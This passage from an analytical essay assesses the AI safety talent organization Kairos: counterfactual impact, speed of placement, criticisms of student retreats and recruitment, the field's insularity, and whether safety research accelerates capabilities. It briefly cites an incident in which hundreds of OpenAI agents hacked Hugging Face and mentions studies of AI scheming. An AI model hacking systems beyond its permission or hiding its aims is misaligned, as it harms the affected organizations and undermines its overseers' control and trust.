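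The evidence is consistent with anything from about eight additional people to most of the 80, and nobody seems to have done the work needed to narrow that range. Clay collected more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships and publicly asked for an estimate of the proportion who would have entered AI safety without the fellowships. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* found no sign that anyone had produced one. It also found that some programs give different placement figures on different pages.

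SPAR is unusually well placed to test whether it makes a difference. It rejects thousands of applicants each round, and some of them must be nearly as good as the people it accepts. Kairos could run the same automated search on applicants whom a mentor ranked just below the last person accepted. If they were in the field almost as often as the people accepted, SPAR would be adding little.

The best available evidence on student groups is what their organizers say. An organizer at the University of Turin, quoted on Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* page, believes the group there would not exist without the program. Kairos chose the quotation, but the claim is believable because there is often nobody else on a campus to start such a group. It doesn't show whether the group's members would have found AI safety another way.

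### How soon they arrive

Kairos has lowered its estimate of how long participants take to have an impact. For the most promising, the estimate is now five to nine months instead of one to three years. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, and says that more people now drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to work on AI safety.

Some of the fall could come from how recently these people joined. Suppose 30 people from every cohort eventually find jobs in the field, ten within nine months, ten after a year and a half and ten after two and a half years. Nine months in, only the first ten have found jobs, so it looks as if everyone who finds a job does so quickly. The slower cases from 2024 have had time to appear, but someone who started a SPAR project in February 2026 could not have taken a year to find a job by the time Kairos published its estimate that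 same year.

A fairer comparison would check whether the share of each cohort with a job within nine months of starting has risen. Kairos may have done something like this, since it says a large number of people are converting unusually fast compared with its early days, but it has published no figures by cohort. And if Kairos picks out its most promising people partly by how quickly they move into full-time work, that group would look fast because of how it was selected.

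Other people in the field have also seen newcomers progress this quickly. Bergal has seen many people become useful in less than a year, including some university students. Chin and Rodskog say it is "not uncommon" for top talent to go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months. Neither source is independent of Kairos, since Bergal works for its main funder and Chin and Rodskog run a project that it pays for. But in 2025 the Chicago organizer estimated that a very junior student would take three years or more to reach an organization that does good research. Both could be right, since Kairos is describing its best people and the Chicago organizer is describing a typical beginner.

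Clubs have disagreed about what to do if advanced AI is coming soon. Advice written for organizers in early 2025, after a workshop in Berkeley, was to prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. It cited researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all remote jobs by the end of 2027. A commenter replied that people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the field's best work, and that undergraduates would often look more promising than graduate students over two years. The author found this encouraging because clubs attract undergraduates more easily.

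Georgia Tech's organizers decided in 2025 to spend less time training new undergraduates, partly because of timelines. Undergraduates still took about 70 of the 169 course places the following year. The Chicago organizer thought very short timelines unlikely and preferred to plan for at least five years left, because a student group can make the most difference in that case. Students who expected less time tended to drop out, as three at Chicago had done.

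Even people who enter the field quickly may be too late to contribute as researchers. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half the people who start seriously on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability. The commenter already favored putting less effort into recruiting beginners. Another commenter replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the situation, and very little from research. The first agreed that the worry applied much less to policy and communications.

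Topaz and colleagues also think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other work. If they are right, a student who can organize people is more likely to remain useful to the field than one who has just learned to run experiments. A campus club is one of the few places to practice organizing, so it is a problem for Kairos that most of the students it pays to run clubs would rather do research.

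## Objections to how students are recruited and where they end up

Kairos's last premise is that the people it recruits make harm from advanced AI less likely. Some critics doubt this because they think student groups talk people into beliefs they haven't examined, or keep them away from academics who would challenge those beliefs. Others don't object to the recruits but suspect that much of their work helps AI companies move faster.

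### The Columbia complaint

In 2023 a student called Dave resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group and explained why in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. Three months after getting involved, Dave had gone to a conference in San Francisco and then to a retreat where nearly everyone said that AI safety was the most important problem. Dave knew too little to disagree and came home convinced. Dave took several months to notice how little thought had gone into this belief. People in the movement had welcomed it without asking for reasons, and asked for them only once Dave began to doubt it.

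Dave then treated other students much the same way. At the end of an introductory course, Dave asked five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. Dave pushed those two to apply for conferences and advanced workshops, and didn't follow up with the three who had named climate change or global health. A club that does this every semester will end up full of people who agree with each other, even if it never persuades anyone.

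Dave thought retreats were worse. Students spend days in an unfamiliar place, hear confident claims about subjects they don't know, and have no time to look up the counterarguments. They also don't want to contradict their hosts. Dave wrote that retreats "disable people's epistemic immune system", so students may accept an idea whether or not the case for it is good. But Dave suspected that the post overstated how much discussion leaders influence people, since those who get deeply involved often held similar views already. The University of British Columbia survey, in which a course barely changed career intentions, is consistent with that suspicion, though the course consisted of weekly meetings, not a retreat.

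The head of CEA's university groups team replied that the team had worried about these problems for some time. The team interviews organizers and puts counterarguments to them. It most often turns groups down because their organizers agree with the ideas without understanding the arguments. The head admitted that the team makes mistakes in this screening. They called retreats high-variance but rejected the immune-system comparison. They thought that students rarely get time to think about big questions, and that meeting people who work on a problem shows students they could work on it too. They also wanted students to have other communities to go back to.

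The reply works better for organizers than for retreats. Interviewing organizers can show whether they know the counterarguments, but it doesn't give students at a five-day retreat time to find them.

Part of Dave's complaint doesn't apply to Kairos. Columbia's course started with charity and animal welfare and, according to Dave, steered people towards AI, but a student who joins an AI safety club already knows what it is about. One commenter on Dave's post suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, and Kairos's separation from CEA is a step in that direction.

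The objection to retreats has become more relevant. The workshops Dave sent students to included those of the Global Challenges Project, which Kairos now runs. Kairos considers short workshops the best way it knows to persuade people who have already heard of AI safety to work on it full time. It expected to hold six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. A high rate of career changes would be good news if participants had thought the decision through, but we would also expect a high rate if Dave's account is right, so counting jobs can't show which is the case. A mistake is also more serious now that some of Kairos's participants are leaving university or well-paid jobs.

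### A weekend with AISST and MAIA

*Are we cooked?*, by a Carnegie Mellon student, describes a more recent event, a three-day workshop held by the Harvard and MIT clubs in late March 2026. It was for people who had already shown an interest in AI safety, often through a reading group at their own university. On the flight there, the student wrote that they thought companies exaggerated the arms race with China to escape regulation, that the world would not end within five years, and that students should not drop out.

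Some of what followed resembles Dave's retreat. On the first day, a speaker from Anthropic asked the audience how likely they thought AI was to kill more than a billion people under various conditions. By that night the student, who had arrived "very anti-company", was wondering whether working at OpenAI might be fine if one had good intentions. The next day they talked and thought about AI safety almost continuously from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. Several speakers suggested that AI could automate their research within two or three years. Only one of that day's talks came from academia. The student felt alone for a couple of days afterwards, and learned that other workshop attendees feel the same.

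But there was also plenty of open disagreement. The student argued with other participants about the effects of AI and, on the bus back, about short timelines and whether to go into academia. The professor who spoke had a long conversation with the student about when a PhD is worth doing. The student also learned that many people who expected superintelligence soon wanted strong regulation. They went home taking the case for rapid progress more seriously but still unsure about it, and they still favored regulation and planned to go to graduate school.

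This is a much healthier outcome than Dave's. Writing down their opinions beforehand probably helped the student see which ones had changed, and any workshop could ask participants to do the same. This is only one account, though, and someone who publishes their doubts is probably better than most at resisting pressure. AISST and MAIA, not Kairos, ran this workshop, but Kairos's workshops are for a similar audience and may well have a similar mix of pressure and argument.

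### Pay and professors

In July 2023 the Washington Post published an investigation into how wealthy donors were recruiting students to work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent. Its university fellowship paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance, and gave their groups up to $100,000 a year for expenses. Dave, who had been paid to run the Columbia group, called the amount outrageous and said it had not made the job feel more serious.

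This objection is mostly out of date. Kairos' Pathfinder Fellowship, announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, replaced the scheme that the Post had criticized, and it doesn't pay undergraduates for their time. Students can still get free food, books and trips, which may make them less inclined to argue with their hosts, but these perks are much less likely than a salary to embarrass a club.

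The Post also quoted a plan by Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's AI safety group in 2022. The group would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", because some people considered the field disreputable. But skeptical professors are the people on campus best able to find mistakes in the group's arguments, and new undergraduates are among the least able. A new club had some reason to be careful in 2022, when a dismissive professor could have hurt its reputation. That reason had weakened by the time the article appeared, when Stanford's computer science department was already preparing a regular course on alignment.

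Pathfinder's public description neither repeats nor reverses Mukobi's advice. Kairos lists workshops on campus outreach, in-person courses and involving graduate students, but doesn't mention professors. Students can bring professors in, however. In a 2024 survey by MATS, one former participant reported that they had gotten more people at their university interested in alignment and that their adviser was about to teach a course on safety.

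Other critics in the article thought the movement was drawing attention away from harm that AI already does. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, said the conversation had been "hijacked". She and others wanted more attention for problems such as racist mortgage algorithms and companies that use artists' work without paying. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that harms like algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but that these harms and the catastrophic risks both arose because AI systems did not behave as their programmers intended. Open Philanthropy had focused on the catastrophic risks partly because too few others did.

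Levine's common cause fits a biased mortgage algorithm fairly well, but not the artists' complaint, since a company that trains a model on their work without paying is doing what it intended. The argument from neglect is better, and the risks look less hypothetical than they did in 2023. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, cites an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident fell far short of human extinction, but it is the kind of behavior the clubs had been warning about.

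The Post's description of recruiting at elite universities still holds. The Kairos-funded AI Safety Seeding Initiative counts some 200,000 students at top-30 US universities that have no club. Pathfinder also supports groups at less famous universities and in other countries, so the bias affects where Kairos looks for new founders more than whom it helps.

### A field outside the university

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in the AI publication Transformer, makes a similar complaint about the whole field. Young researchers can get training, funding and readers without leaving a small community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. They often publish on preprint servers or LessWrong, where their work may never be peer reviewed. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so this criticism comes from within the community it describes.

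Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Another group compared studies of scheming, in which an AI hides what it is trying to do, with ape-language research from 50 years ago. They warned that tight-knit groups tend to find what they expect.

Defenders argue that universities are too slow and too poor for much of this work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and the field has moved on by then. Peer review in machine learning also has serious problems, including reviewers who use ChatGPT to do the work. Being separate from academia has probably helped safety researchers move faster, but it has also meant less outside scrutiny of their claims.

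SPAR does better than this suggests. It says that ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, have accepted some of its research, so people outside the community have reviewed at least part of it. Talent Commons, the shared database of applicants, is harder to judge. One researcher told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. The database could help by introducing good mentees to employers who have never met them. But Kairos wants it to become the standard way to find candidates, and if it did, a handful of training programs would largely determine whom employers notice. Candidates can see their own profiles and opt out, though opting out would hurt their chances of being hired if everyone hired this way.

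### Does safety research speed up AI?

A commenter on Kairos's funding announcement asked how Kairos would ensure that its trainees did not help AI companies move faster. Companies may be unable to release or sell a model until it is safe enough, so better safety research can help them release it sooner. The commenter imagined that the current speed of progress requires nine capabilities researchers, who make AI more powerful, for every safety researcher. They asked whether a program that trained equal numbers of both would then speed progress up or slow it down.

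Suppose there are 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and a program adds 50 of each. The safety share rises from 10 percent to 13.6 percent. If the two kinds of work are independent, safety work grows by half while capabilities work grows by less than 6 percent, which looks like a good trade.

Now suppose that companies need one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers to make progress, and that high salaries make capabilities researchers easy to hire. With 100 safety researchers, companies can use only 900 capabilities researchers. With 150, they can use 1,350, so they hire 400 more in addition to the 50 the program trained.

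| | Capabilities researchers | Safety researchers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After, if the work is independent | 950 | 150 | 13.6% |
| After, if safety is the bottleneck | 1,350 | 150 | 10% |

In the bottleneck case, the safety share ends up where it started, and if progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers, AI develops 50 percent faster. The program's 50 capabilities researchers don't change this result, because companies would have filled those jobs anyway. A program that trained only safety researchers would have the same effect.

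The organizer of a university AI safety group, who knows Kairos's programs but does not work there, defended Kairos. They said it screens hard for people who care about AI going well and helps them think through questions such as whether to work on safety at an AI company. They also argued that safety is so neglected that training one capabilities researcher for each safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile, and thought Kairos's actual ratio was much better. The commenter replied that the organizer hadn't really addressed the worry. The commenter wanted a robust program that encourages people to leave jobs where they are making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good track record of this.

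I think the commenter was right about the reply.

Screening reduces the number of trainees who go into capabilities research, and neglectedness makes each safety researcher more valuable, but both arguments assume that safety and capabilities work are independent. The organizer's better point was that Kairos also trains people for policy and political work, which doesn't help a company finish its next model. The commenter agreed that Kairos's other fellowships seemed more straightforwardly good, but didn't know how much of the $50 million would go to them.

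Which case is closer to the truth depends partly on the kind of research. Teaching a model to follow instructions also makes it a better product, and a commenter on *Do AI safety talent programmes work* noted serious disagreement about whether training models on human feedback has been good or bad for safety. But testing a model for dangerous abilities can give a company a reason to delay it.

The bottleneck case also depends on companies waiting for safety researchers instead of going ahead without them. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 to join METR, believes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. If so, a shortage of safety researchers does little to slow companies down, and adding more would speed them up by much less than 50 percent. Research that makes models more useful would probably still cause some acceleration.

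### Leaving the companies

In October 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter in Transformer titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and he rejected each company's argument that it had to win because only it would use the technology responsibly. The letter is also a recruiting appeal, as Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safe AI, and wrote that groups like it lack time and people.

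The worked example also helps in judging this advice. If safety researchers are the bottleneck, companies will slow down when they leave. If companies would carry on without them, fewer people will be checking the most powerful models, and leaving is worthwhile only if the researchers do more good elsewhere.

For Kairos, the question matters most when a mentee chooses a first job. The best available figures come from other programs. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay's analysis of fellowship alumni, found that most of those working in AI safety were at nonprofits. Clay estimated in the comments that about 30 people, or 4.5 percent, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams, though some of them may not do capabilities research. In the 2024 MATS survey, one of the 72 respondents in the main results worked on capabilities. MATS also disclosed two more from later responses.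 Two of these three people worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model.

These rates are far better than one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher, but they leave out the companies' safety teams. Those teams are the people Bengio was addressing and the people who matter in the bottleneck case.

Kairos reports a total of about 80 people in full-time roles but doesn't break it down by employer. SPAR says its research has led to job offers but doesn't name who made them. Kairos also doesn't say whether a safety team at Anthropic or OpenAI passes its test for employers. The total would presumably exclude a former mentee who now makes models more powerful. Kairos could extend its automated search to everyone who joined an AI company and publish how many work on safety and how many on capabilities.
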